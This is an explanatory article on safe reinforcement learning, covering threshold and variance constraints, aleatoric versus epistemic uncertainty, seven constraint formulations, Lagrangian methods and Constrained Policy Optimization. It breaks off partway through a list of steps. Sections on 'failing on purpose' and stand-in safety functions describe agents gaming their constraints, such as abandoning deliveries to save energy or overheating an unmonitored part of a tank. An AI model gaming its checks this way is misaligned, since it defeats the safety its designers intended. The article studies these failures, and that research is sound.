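# Safety thresholds and variance limits as constraints on learning agents

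## How a learning agent can be constrained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Nobody shows the agent the right action, and some of the actions it tries can break equipment or hurt people. The field of safe reinforcement learning addresses this risk. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers methods that aim only for safe behaviour once learning is over, as well as methods that also restrict what the agent may try as it learns.

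Two kinds of constraint on learning agents are common in the literature. A threshold rule requires a safety function, a measure of how safe things are, to stay above a set value. A variance rule requires the spread or uncertainty of results to stay below a bound. Both rules can apply, for example, to a machine that is learning to move.

### A robot learning to walk

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram, four-legged robot that learns to walk from its own movements in about an hour. At every step the agent receives the robot's *state*, which here is 24 numbers giving the angle and speed of each of eight joints, the rotation and acceleration of the body, and the direction in which the robot should go. The agent then chooses an *action*, eight numbers that set a target position for each joint. The *reward* is the distance the body has moved in the wanted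 direction since the previous step.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers both deterministic policies, which fix one action per state, and stochastic ones, which give each possible action a probability. A good policy collects a large total over time, even if some single steps earn little. That total is the *return*:

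R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a centimetre gained a hundred steps from now counts a little over a third as much as one gained now.

The same policy earns a different return on each run, because a foot slips or the power cable catches a leg. The usual aim is therefore to maximize the *expected return*, E(R), which is the average over many runs. García and Fernández define the return as an expected sum and then take its expectation again, but their formulas make sense only if R is the random total of one run, since a fixed average has no variance to limit.

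An agent that always repeats the best action it knows will never find a better one, so it has to explore. The most common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. Lupu and colleagues set ε to about 0.26 for one of their two algorithms, so roughly one decision in four was a random pick from eight leg movements. Their other algorithm began with a period of purely random movement. They shortened that period from the software's default of 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random movements could damage the robot, and the algorithm learned about as well. They also fitted oversized motors and restricted the joints so that the legs could not hit each other. Walking still wore holes in the feet, and in one trial a leg broke, possibly because a screw was missing, and took ten minutes to repair.

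Losing ten minutes and a 3D-printed part to a failed trial is tolerable, but a failed trial with a helicopter can destroy it. García and Fernández use the helicopter to explain the problem with random exploration in general. The agent has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, and it cannot recover from some states. They conclude that in high-risk settings no agent can avoid every undesirable situation without some knowledge from outside its own experience. Many of the safer algorithms therefore start from a safe seed, which is one or more inputs already known to be harmless.

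An agent may cause harm because of its reward as well as its random movements. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, simulated a 60-kilogram four-legged robot and set a limit of 0.2 radians, about 11°, on how far its body should tilt sideways or lengthways. When they rewarded only forward speed, the robot tilted by more than 30° during training, and they estimated the probability of a violation at 0.85. The reward did not depend on tilt, so the agent had no reason to avoid it. They then added penalties for tilting and increased their weight as the robot neared the limit. The robot reached the same final speed, about 0.6 metres per second, and broke the limit once in 50,000 time steps.

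That result shows that a limit need not reduce speed, though this depends on how the limit is enforced. Two other methods that kept the robot almost entirely within the same bounds reached only about 0.3 metres per second. The robot's body also matters. The growing penalties did not eliminate falls on a simulated one-legged hopper, which falls far more easily. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, reports the underlying problem in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks, where unconstrained agents earned high returns while violating the limits on safety costs.

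### The constrained criterion

Without constraints, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return. García and Fernández give the name *constrained criterion* to the version that adds conditions:

maximise E(R) over all policies π, subject to hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every constraint i

Each hᵢ is a quantity and each αᵢ is the threshold it must not exceed. If a quantity has to stay high, the sign is ≥ instead. The agent looks for the best policy among those that meet all the conditions. For the walking robot, h could be the tilt of the body and α a limit of 0.2 radians (about 11°). A policy that tilts the body 30° is then ruled out, even if it walks twice as fast.

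A constraint differs from a fixed penalty for risk. García and Fernández class the penalty approach separately, as a risk-sensitive criterion with the form E(R) − βω, where ω measures the risk and β sets its weight. Under that criterion, enough extra return can offset any amount of risk, whereas no amount of return makes up for violating a constraint. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because many algorithms enforce a constraint through a penalty whose weight they keep adjusting, as Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong did.

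García and Fernández describe hᵢ as a function related to the return, but not all of the four kinds of constraint they name involve the return.

| Constraint | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on expected return | E(R) ≥ α | An operator has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it without letting average performance fall below a safety margin |
| Ceiling on the variance of the return | Var(R) ≤ α | An investor divides money between safe assets and assets that may default |
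| Ability to return to a safe state | The agent can get back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability | A helicopter must not enter a state from which it cannot recover |
| Limits specific to the task | Depends on the problem | A tax-collection system in New York State had to respect legal, business and resource limits |

A floor on expected return protects people and equipment only if the reward accounts for the harm. In the walking example, it would not have limited tilt, since the reward measured only distance. Requiring that the agent be able to return to a safe state instead constrains what it can still do after an action, regardless of how much reward it collects.

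Nine years later, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the constrained criterion as a prevalent approach. They write the constraint as f(π) ≤ 0, which is equivalent to h ≤ α if f stands for h − α. They then show how seven common formulations relate to each other, most of which limit a cost, a signal that counts harm. They also cover constraints on the variance of the return and on the ability to get back to safety, but outside the framework in which they prove those relations, so the theory is best developed for thresholds on costs.

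García and Fernández see three weaknesses in the constrained criterion. Someone has to choose α, and a bad choice makes the constraint too permissive or too restrictive. The criterion does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. And a limit on the return or its variance does not suit most risky domains, because risk and variance do not always go together. For example, a robot that falls on its third step every time has a return with almost no variance.

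### Two meanings of variance

The word "variance" covers two different things in this literature, and a limit on one behaves quite unlike a limit on the other.

*Outcome variance* is how much results differ between runs because the world is random. For example, if a coin is known to be fair and heads scores 1 and tails 0, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. After a thousand tosses, the variance of the next toss is still 0.25, because tossing the coin doesn't make it less random.

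*Predictive variance* is the uncertainty in a model's prediction for an input on which it has little data. It can be high even when outcome variance is zero. For example, a factory press may deliver exactly the same force at every stroke, but before anyone has switched it on, an engineer may think the force could be anywhere between 10 and 50 tonnes, and a model of the press would predict a wide range. Measuring one stroke would remove nearly all of that uncertainty.

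Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty, for randomness that no further information can remove, and epistemic uncertainty, for ignorance that information can remove. The textbook example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin flip. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, make much the same distinction between inherent uncertainty and parametric uncertainty, which is imperfect knowledge of the problem's parameters.

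Most real cases mix the two. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. The variance of the next toss is 0.25, the same as for the fair coin, so the total variance alone can't distinguish them. Either version of this coin has an outcome variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The remaining 0.04 comes from not knowing which version it is, and enough tosses will remove it.

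The effect of a variance limit over time depends on whether the variance comes from the environment or from the model's lack of data. If a walking policy exceeds the limit because the floor is slippery, more trials of the same policy on that floor will not bring it under the limit; the policy has to change. If a gait exceeds the limit only because the model has no data on anything like it, data from similar gaits can bring it under, and the agent is then allowed to try it. The data must be relevant, though. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives the example of a hidden fact that can be observed under only one of two conditions. No amount of data from the other condition reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation under the right condition removes it. Similarly, a thousand hours of walking on a dry floor may provide very little information about walking on ice.

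### Two wordings of a variance limit

García and Fernández (2015) limit the variance of a policy's return, allowing only policies with Var(R) ≤ α. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) surveys problems in which a bad trial can wreck a machine or endanger a life. Citing García and Fernández, it describes approaches that permit evaluations, meaning trials in the real system, only while "the expected variance of their output" stays within a threshold.

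With the same variance and threshold, Kim and colleagues' rule is stricter than García and Fernández's condition. Taken by itself, García and Fernández's condition limits only the policy that the agent accepts as a solution, while Kim and colleagues' rule requires every policy to meet the limit before the agent tries it. A robot might practise for 500 episodes, changing its policy a little each time. If the first 499 policies exceed the variance limit and the last one meets it, the robot has found an acceptable solution under García and Fernández's condition but has broken Kim and colleagues' rule 499 times. An agent that follows Kim and colleagues' rule at every trial will end with a policy that satisfies the limit, provided that it settles on a policy it tried.

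García and Fernández say that constrained methods explore only within the region that counts as safe, but they also list the failure to prevent short-term disasters among the drawbacks. The variance method they cite, by Tamar and colleagues, supports the second claim. It subtracts a penalty when the variance exceeds the bound, and its solutions approach the bound only as the penalty grows. Tamar and colleagues left for future work an alternative that would keep every intermediate policy within the bound. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate what the method does.

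With ordinary threshold constraints, too, an agent can end up safe without having learned safely. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite an earlier comparison in which a four-legged robot, trained with an algorithm designed to respect constraints, still violated them about 960 times per 1,000 episodes. The same algorithm had no violations in their own simulation, so the number depends heavily on the set-up. Still, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), many methods can commit significant violations during training, particularly when the agent explores new states or actions.

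Kim and colleagues do not make clear which variance they mean by "expected variance". A single trial gives one result, which has no spread, so a check made before the trial has to use an estimate. That estimate could be a forecast of how widely the results will scatter (outcome variance), or it could equally be the model's uncertainty about the result (predictive variance). The formal problem in their survey does not settle the matter, because it includes safety functions with thresholds, sⱼ(x) ≥ hⱼ, and the ability to move between safe states, but no variance limit. Where variance does appear in their account of safe learning, the agent often seeks it out. For example, one algorithm they review picks the input with the highest variance among those it expects to be safe, because it will learn most from that trial.

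Each reading leads to a different kind of algorithm. Later sections examine García and Fernández's limit on a policy's return, and then the limit on every trial, with both outcome variance and predictive variance.

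## What a threshold on a safety function can mean

A limit of 0.2 radians on a walking robot's tilt could mean that the average tilt over a run must stay within the limit, that the robot may exceed it in at most a set share of runs, or that the robot must not exceed it at any step. A robot that tilts 0.1 radians for 99 steps and then falls over, at 1.5 radians, has an average tilt of 0.11 radians, so it meets the limit on average tilt.

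Most versions of the rule use a cost c(s, a), which measures the harm done when the agent takes action a in state s. In the simplest case, a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0. The total cost of a run is the sum of its costs from step 0 to the last step, H, and may include a discount factor γ, as the return does. The threshold is ξ. Reversing the sign of the cost turns a ceiling on it into a floor on a safety function, so the same reasoning applies to both.

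### Limits on an average

García and Fernández attribute the floor on expected return, E(R) ≥ α, to Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.) But Geibel's own constraint uses two reward signals. The agent maximises the expected total of one while keeping the expected total of the other above a threshold. In his example, a battery-powered robot collects items. The first signal counts the items, and the second is the negative of the energy used, so a threshold of −100 limits expected energy use to 100 units.

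When the same signal defines both return and safety, a floor on expected return can't change which policy is best. If the policy with the highest expected return falls below the floor, so does every other policy. The floor matters only for the policies the agent tries while learning. With separate signals for reward and safety, the policy that collects the most items may use too much energy, so the agent has to use another.

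Geibel also saw a problem with applying the battery limit to average energy use, since the robot should never run out of energy, or should do so only with some small probability. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, and the robot uses 60 in nine runs out of ten and needs 150 in the tenth. It needs 69 units on average, well within the limit, but gets stranded in one run out of ten.

### Seven forms of the constraint

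The survey by Wachi and colleagues collects seven common forms. In the table, c_h is the cost at step h, and u_h is 1 if the state at step h is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

| Form | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γʰc_h] ≤ ξ | The average total over many runs stays within the limit |
| Expected time in unsafe states | E[Σ γʰu_h] ≤ ξ | The average number of unsafe steps stays within the limit |
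| Chance of ever being unsafe | P(u_h = 1 for some h) ≤ ξ | Only a limited share of runs may include an unsafe state |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_h] ≤ ξ_h for every h | Each step has its own limit on its average cost |
| Total cost in every run | P(Σ γʰc_h ≤ ξ) = 1 | No run may exceed the limit |
| Fixed limit at every step | P(c_h ≤ ξ) = 1 for every h | No step of any run may exceed the limit |
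| Changing limit at every step | P(c_h ≤ ξ_h) = 1 for every h | The same, but the limit may differ from step to step, like a speed limit along a road |

A limit on expected total cost is one of the most popular forms. The total cost has the same mathematical structure as the return, so an algorithm can add the two together and learn from the sum, as a later section explains. The last three forms require safety with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues note that these three usually lead to safer behavior and lower reward.

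Researchers also use forms outside this list. Geibel proposed limiting how often the total for a single run may exceed its budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does this by requiring the total cost to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ, so up to one run in twenty may exceed the budget if δ is 0.05, and none may if δ is 0. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires h(x) ≤ 0 at every step, where h is a function of the state x that is positive only outside the safe region. This constraint needs no probability because the current state and action fully determine the next state in that model.

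### A policy that crashes in 1% of runs

Suppose a drone crashes in 1% of its runs. A crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting. The designer sets a limit of 0.05 expected crashes per run, which the drone easily meets with 0.01. But if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one crash in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a drone exactly at the limit, the chance is 99.4%. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any crash in 100 runs needs a limit of about 0.0005 per run, about a hundred times lower.

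Most of the other forms would also admit this drone at a threshold of 0.05:

- Its chance of ever being unsafe is 0.01.
- Its total cost stays within 0.05 in 99% of runs, so it meets a requirement of 95%.
- If a normal run earns a return of 10 and a crashed run earns nothing, its expected return is 9.9, which clears a floor of 9.

Whether a drone meets a limit on expected cost at each step depends on when its crashes happen. If a run has 100 steps and the designer splits the 0.05 equally, the limit is 0.0005 per step. A drone whose 1% crash risk is spread evenly over the run has an expected cost of 0.0001 at each step and meets the limit, but one that takes the whole risk on landing has an expected cost of 0.01 at that step and exceeds it.

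If the threshold is below 1, the three forms that require certainty all rule the drone out, because a run with a crash has a cost of 1. A budget of 1 per run would allow every run to end in a crash.

These forms would also rule out a drone that crashes once in a billion runs. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider it impossible in general to avoid dangerous states completely, and where that is true, no policy satisfies a requirement of certainty. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require their constraint to hold with probability 1, but their algorithm guarantees it only with high probability. Their motivating example is a Mars rover, for which one violation may be catastrophic, so safety "on average" is not enough.

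All of these limits apply to one run at a time. Kim and colleagues add a limit that covers all of learning, a budget of failures after which the algorithm has to stop. In many problems the budget is zero. Over 100 runs, the drone would have a 63% chance of exceeding a budget of zero crashes and a 26% chance of exceeding a budget of one.

### Failing on purpose

When a constraint limits the probability of failure, an agent may fail as often as the limit allows. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The controller has two options. One has zero cost and always ends unsafe. The other has a cost of 1 and ends safe half of the time. The constraint requires safety in at least 25% of runs. The lowest-cost policy that meets it picks between the options by tossing a fair coin, so it chooses certain failure in half of its runs.

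Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6 while saving energy. The standard controller sometimes abandoned the delivery, because a failed run used little energy. They then changed the objective to count only the energy used in safe runs. Over 1,000 simulations, the new controller used an average of 19.7 units of energy in its successful runs, compared with 21.8 for the standard controller, although its failed runs could use a lot of energy.

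Whether this trade is acceptable depends on the harm. If a cooling system saves money by letting a building reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer, the occupants lose a little comfort, and the system can bring the temperature down again. But an airline cannot make up for a crash by saving fuel.

### Which forms imply which

If no run exceeds a total cost of ξ, the average can't exceed it either, but the average can stay within ξ while some runs exceed it, as in the drone example. Wachi and colleagues define two relations between forms of constraint. Form A *transforms* into form B if, for every constraint written in form A, some constraint in form B admits exactly the same policies. Form B is a *conservative approximation* of form A if it admits only some of the policies that A admits.

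A limit on the total cost of every run transforms into a changing limit at every step, where the changing limit is the budget still left. If the budget is 1 and the robot has used 0.7, the next step may cost at most 0.3. With discounting, the remaining budget η follows the rule

η₀ = ξ, η_{h+1} = (η_h − c_h) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs, which lets the same budget cover more of them. The total stays within ξ exactly when each step's cost is within the budget left at that step. The agent doesn't know these limits in advance, but it knows each one by the time it applies, which is all that Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues require.

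The proof works only if costs are never negative. A robot that can recharge might use 120 units from a 100-unit battery, add 50 at a charging point and finish with a net use of 70, which is within its budget. But its battery would have run out before it reached the charging point. McMahan and Zhu, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a constraint that excludes such a run because the agent must stay within its budget at all times.

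A budget also makes learning harder, because the right action now depends on how much of it the agent has already used. McMahan and Zhu show that a policy based only on the current state is no longer enough, and that some optimal policy also tracks the cumulative cost. Geibel had tried this in 2006, in a comparison of four methods on randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states. The method that added the accumulated cost to the state did worst. It had many more states to learn about and had to round the costs into intervals.

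Wachi and colleagues state that a limit on expected total cost transforms into limits on the expected cost at each step. The limit for a step is the average budget remaining when the agent reaches it. This amount depends on the costs the policy incurred earlier, so each policy has its own set of limits. Fixed limits can't replace the limit on the total. Suppose a run has two steps, each step can cost 0 or 1, and the expected total must be at most 1. An agent may then incur a cost of 1 at either step, but not at both. Fixed limits that allow either choice must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow a total cost of 2. A designer therefore can't use the result to work out limits for each step in advance.

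Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues had earlier claimed that even a limit on expected time in unsafe states can be transformed into a limit that holds at every step with certainty. They did this by defining the cost of a step as the *probability* of being in an unsafe state. Under this definition, the drone's cost never exceeds 0.01, so it meets a limit of 0.05 "with certainty" but still crashes in 1% of runs. The later survey instead classifies the limit on expected time as a limit on an average.

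The chance of ever being unsafe is harder to work with, so most researchers limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This number is the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe, and the probability of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than that sum. A limit of 0.05 on the expected number therefore guarantees that at most 5% of runs include an unsafe state. The limit is conservative because it also rejects some agents that are unsafe in fewer than 5% of runs. For example, if a robot enters a forbidden zone in 1% of runs and stays there for 20 steps each time, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2, which is over the limit.

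The guarantee also no longer holds if the designer discounts the costs. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe state at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so a policy that is certain to crash at step 300 would satisfy a limit of 0.05. Wachi and colleagues define the limit on expected time in unsafe states with a discount factor below 1, but their proof of the guarantee sets it to 1.

If an unsafe state ends the run, the probability of reaching one equals the expected undiscounted total of a cost that is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, as Geibel and Wysotzki prove. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the expected cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability in general, although a suitable cost can guarantee a limit on the probability. Schmid and colleagues describe how to make the two equivalent by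 adding a yes/no variable to the state that records whether the system has already been unsafe, so that the cost can count only the first unsafe step. Mestres and colleagues instead train on the probability constraint itself, and have used this method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone.

A cap on the average can also guarantee a limit on how often a run exceeds its budget, but it may rule out safe policies. Geibel derives such a cap from Markov's inequality, which holds that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level d with a probability of at most its average divided by d. Capping average energy use at 1 unit therefore ensures that at most 1% of runs use more than 100 units. But this cap also excludes a robot that uses 50 units in every run and so never exceeds 100. Geibel therefore suggested trying different caps and measuring in test runs how often each resulting policy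 exceeds the budget.

### Who chooses the function and the threshold

People usually supply both the safety function and the threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki use the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include in it a penalty for an explosion that could kill people. A large negative reward for explosions would make the agent avoid them in general, but the operator would not know how likely an explosion still was. Geibel and Wysotzki prefer to have the user set a separate limit on that probability. Taleghan and Dietterich (2018), in *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs*, describe a similar choice in invasive species control, where the manager wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the probability that a native species dies out below a set level.

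The agent may know less than the designer. Kim and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, the threshold is known but the safety function is not. For example, an engineer knows that a motor must stay below 80 °C but not how hot it will get with an untried gait. In the other, the threshold itself is unknown, so the agent finds out whether an input is safe only during or after the trial. As an example of this second case, Kim and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allmendinger and Knowles. Its algorithms searched for good settings on equipment that a bad trial could destroy, without knowing the lethal threshold. They did not try to predict whether a setting was safe before a trial, and only excluded settings from later rounds after they had proved unsafe.

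A threshold can also be too strict to satisfy. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a limit of 0.1 in a state where the safety function is 0.5 for every action. Their method assumes that the agent can make an emergency stop and start again from a safe state. They admit that this is often expensive, particularly in remote or hazardous places, where human help is hard to get.

### When a trial shows only "safe" or "unsafe"

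A safety function is most useful when it gives a number. A tilt of 0.19 radians against a limit of 0.2 is a warning, even though the robot has not broken the limit. In some problems a failed trial gives no number at all, because the simulation crashed or the sample was destroyed. Kim and colleagues handle this by replacing the safety function s with

s′(x) = s(x) if s(x) ≥ h, and −1 if s(x) < h

and requiring s′(x) ≥ 0. Here x is the input and h is the threshold. (The formula needs h to be at least 0, or it would count some safe readings as failures.) A trial just past the limit and a trial far past it both give −1, so the agent can't tell how far it has to back off.

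Some algorithms for this situation learn to classify inputs as safe or unsafe. The simplest that Kim and colleagues review, a 2009 algorithm, gives a new input the same label as the nearest input already tried. Another also receives a risk reading from safe trials near the boundary, so it has some warning as it approaches. Without such readings, the agent has no evidence of where the boundary is until it crosses it.

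Small risks also take many runs to measure if each run is labeled only "crashed" or "did not crash". About 300 runs in a row without a crash are needed to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 1%, and about 6,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.05%.

### When the function measures a stand-in for harm

In most cases the safety function measures something easier to measure than the harm itself. For the chemical plant it measures temperature or pressure, where the harm is an explosion, and for the walking robot it measures tilt, where the harm is a fall or a broken part. A leg broke in the Open Ant trials, possibly because of a missing screw, and a measurement of tilt would not have shown it.

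A stand-in can be wrong in two ways. It may give a false alarm, so the agent avoids something harmless and loses some reward. Or it may miss real harm, which is worse, because the agent is searching for policies that earn a high reward while the measured cost stays low. Suppose a plant yields more when it runs hot, and its only temperature sensor is near the inlet. A policy that overheats the far end of the tank gets the extra yield and meets the constraint. The agent can find such a policy without intending to cheat, just as the delivery robot gave up on deliveries without any such intention.

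A threshold can also fail to distinguish minor harms from serious ones. If every collision has a cost of 1, a policy that brushes against a wall in 4% of runs and a policy that hits a person in 4% of runs both meet a limit of 0.05. A designer can give the two events different costs, but then has to decide how many scrapes are as bad as one injury. Setting a separate limit for each event avoids that decision.

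Performance is another common stand-in for safety. Kim and colleagues note that in many problems the safety function is the objective itself, so an input counts as safe if its result is good enough. This stand-in has the same weakness as a floor on expected return.

The relations between the forms of constraint all take the cost function as given, so they don't help when that function is a poor measure of safety. Even a proof that the cost stays below its limit at every step with certainty doesn't show that the cost measures the right thing.

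### Safety constraints and feasibility constraints

Kim and colleagues separate safety constraints, s(x) ≥ h, from *feasibility constraints*, g(x) ≤ 0, which express what makes a solution usable, such as the range of settings on an instrument or the requirements of a design. A trial that breaks a feasibility constraint may be impossible to carry out or give a useless result, but it has no serious consequences. A trial that breaks a safety constraint can destroy equipment or kill someone. An input can satisfy one kind of constraint and violate the other. For example, a robot's gait may be safe but too slow to be useful, or it may meet the design requirements but burn out a motor.

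Feasibility and safety constraints look the same in notation, since either inequality can be rewritten as the other. The agent may find out that it has broken a feasibility constraint by trying an input, but it needs to be as certain as possible that an input satisfies a safety constraint before trying it. The word "feasible" causes some confusion here, because Geibel and Wysotzki, like Wachi and colleagues, call a policy feasible when it satisfies the *safety* constraint.

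For each of the seven forms in the table, as for the variance limit, the condition may cover every policy that the agent tries or only the final one. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for limits on total cost usually aim to be safe only after learning, while algorithms for limits at every step typically try to guarantee safety during training as well. An algorithm that breaks the limit while it learns is using a safety constraint as if it were a feasibility constraint. This does little damage in a simulation, where a crash wastes computing time, but on a real machine each violation during training can do the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

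## Learning a policy under a limit on expected cost

Among the forms of threshold, a limit on expected total cost has the most developed learning algorithms. Its standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with its own limit. With J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and ξ for the limit, the constrained criterion becomes

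maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ ξ

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are few states, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. A robot controlled by a neural network usually has too many states for this, and nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the agent has to learn from trials. Most algorithms for this replace the limit with a penalty on each unit of cost.

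### A price on cost

The price is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which is never negative. It appears in a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − ξ)

The score L falls by λ for each unit of expected cost above the limit and rises by λ for each unit below it. The agent looks for the policy that maximises L, while the algorithm looks for the λ that minimises it. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers its score without bound. If a policy is within the limit, its lowest score equals its return, at λ = 0. Any policy within the limit therefore has a higher minimum score than any policy that exceeds it.

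For a fixed λ, the term λξ is the same for all policies, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem with reward r − λc at each step. Any standard algorithm can solve it if reward and cost share a discount factor.

Fixing a penalty per unit of cost and then finding the best policy under it does not always solve the original problem. In general, it gives only an upper bound on the best return achievable within the cost limit. *Strong duality* holds when the lowest of these bounds, over all penalties, equals that best return.

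Suppose a delivery robot has two routes and a limit of 25 on its expected cost. The fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 50, and the slow one has a return of 4 and a cost of 10. If the robot takes the fast route with probability 0.375 on each run, its expected cost is 25 and its expected return is 6.25, the highest the limit allows. The Lagrangian subtracts from each route's return a multiplier times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. With a multiplier of 0.15, it equals 6.25 for both the fast route (10 − 0.15 × 25) and the slow one (4 + 0.15 × 15). This is an upper bound on the return the robot can get within the limit, and no other multiplier gives a smaller one. If the robot could not mix its routes, its best permitted return would be 4, but the bound would still be 6.25.

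*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian dual if policies may be random, rewards are bounded and some policy's expected cost is strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*). The proof uses each policy's *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. For any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures, some third policy has that average as its own occupation measure. Return and cost are both linear in these shares, so the third policy's return and cost are the same weighted averages of the first two policies' returns and costs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which gives the result under the other conditions.

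Neural networks can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues showed that this limitation has little effect if the network can closely approximate any policy. An error of ε in the action probabilities changes the occupation measure by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. However, strong duality may fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the constraint must hold for all their plausible values, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) explains.

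The right multiplier may not be enough to find the right policy, even though, according to *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), strong duality makes constrained learning seem no harder than ordinary learning once that multiplier is known. With a multiplier of 0.15, the delivery robot's two routes score the same, so an agent that maximises r − 0.15c could settle on the fast route and its cost of 50. The agent would always take the fast route with any lower multiplier and the slow route with any higher one.

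### Why the price lags behind the cost

Algorithms usually find the price by trial and error, in the following way. The agent runs its current policy π_k, and the algorithm measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α(C(π_k) − ξ))

The step size α sets how quickly the Lagrange multiplier changes. The table shows three updates with a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.05, starting from a multiplier of 0.

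| Policy | λ before the run | Measured cost | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0.05 × 15 = +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.05 × 5 = +0.25 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.05 × (−5) = −0.25 | 0.75 |

While the penalty weight on cost is 0, the agent has no reason to avoid cost. The weight rises only after the agent has run a policy that breaks the limit, so two of these three policies are over it. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above 25, even if the cost is falling. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the weight may be so high that the agent becomes too cautious. The weight then falls, and costly actions become attractive again. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes these swings bigger.

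Starting with a high multiplier avoids the early violations, at least for a while. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set the initial multiplier to 1,000 for a simulated point robot. The robot stayed within its limit but could earn much less reward. They also argue that a high initial multiplier does not solve the problem in general, because the multiplier falls while the agent stays within its limit, and the agent may then learn a new skill that needs a higher one. For example, their simulated four-legged robot, whose multiplier started at 0, roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply before the multiplier could rise enough to control it.

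The *PID Lagrangian* method (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) makes the Lagrange multiplier react faster. The standard update adds up past excesses, and this method also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising. If the response to the current excess is 0.05 per unit and we ignore the response to a rising cost, the three multipliers after the updates in the table become 1.5, 1.25 and 0.5 instead of 0.75, 1.0 and 0.75. The multiplier is higher when the violation is largest and drops faster once the cost falls below the limit. The agent still has to break the limit before the multiplier first rises, unless the designer starts it above 0.

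Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that when the limit is zero, the Lagrange multiplier can only increase, because costs are never negative and so can't fall below the limit. If the multiplier starts low, the agent may behave unsafely for a long time, and if it gets too high, the agent stays too cautious permanently.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training, and not just the last one. It calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the old one. Each update has five steps:

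1. The agent runs its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the policy's expected cost.
2. The algorithm estimates two gradients, g and b, which show how small changes to the policy's parameters would change its return and its cost.
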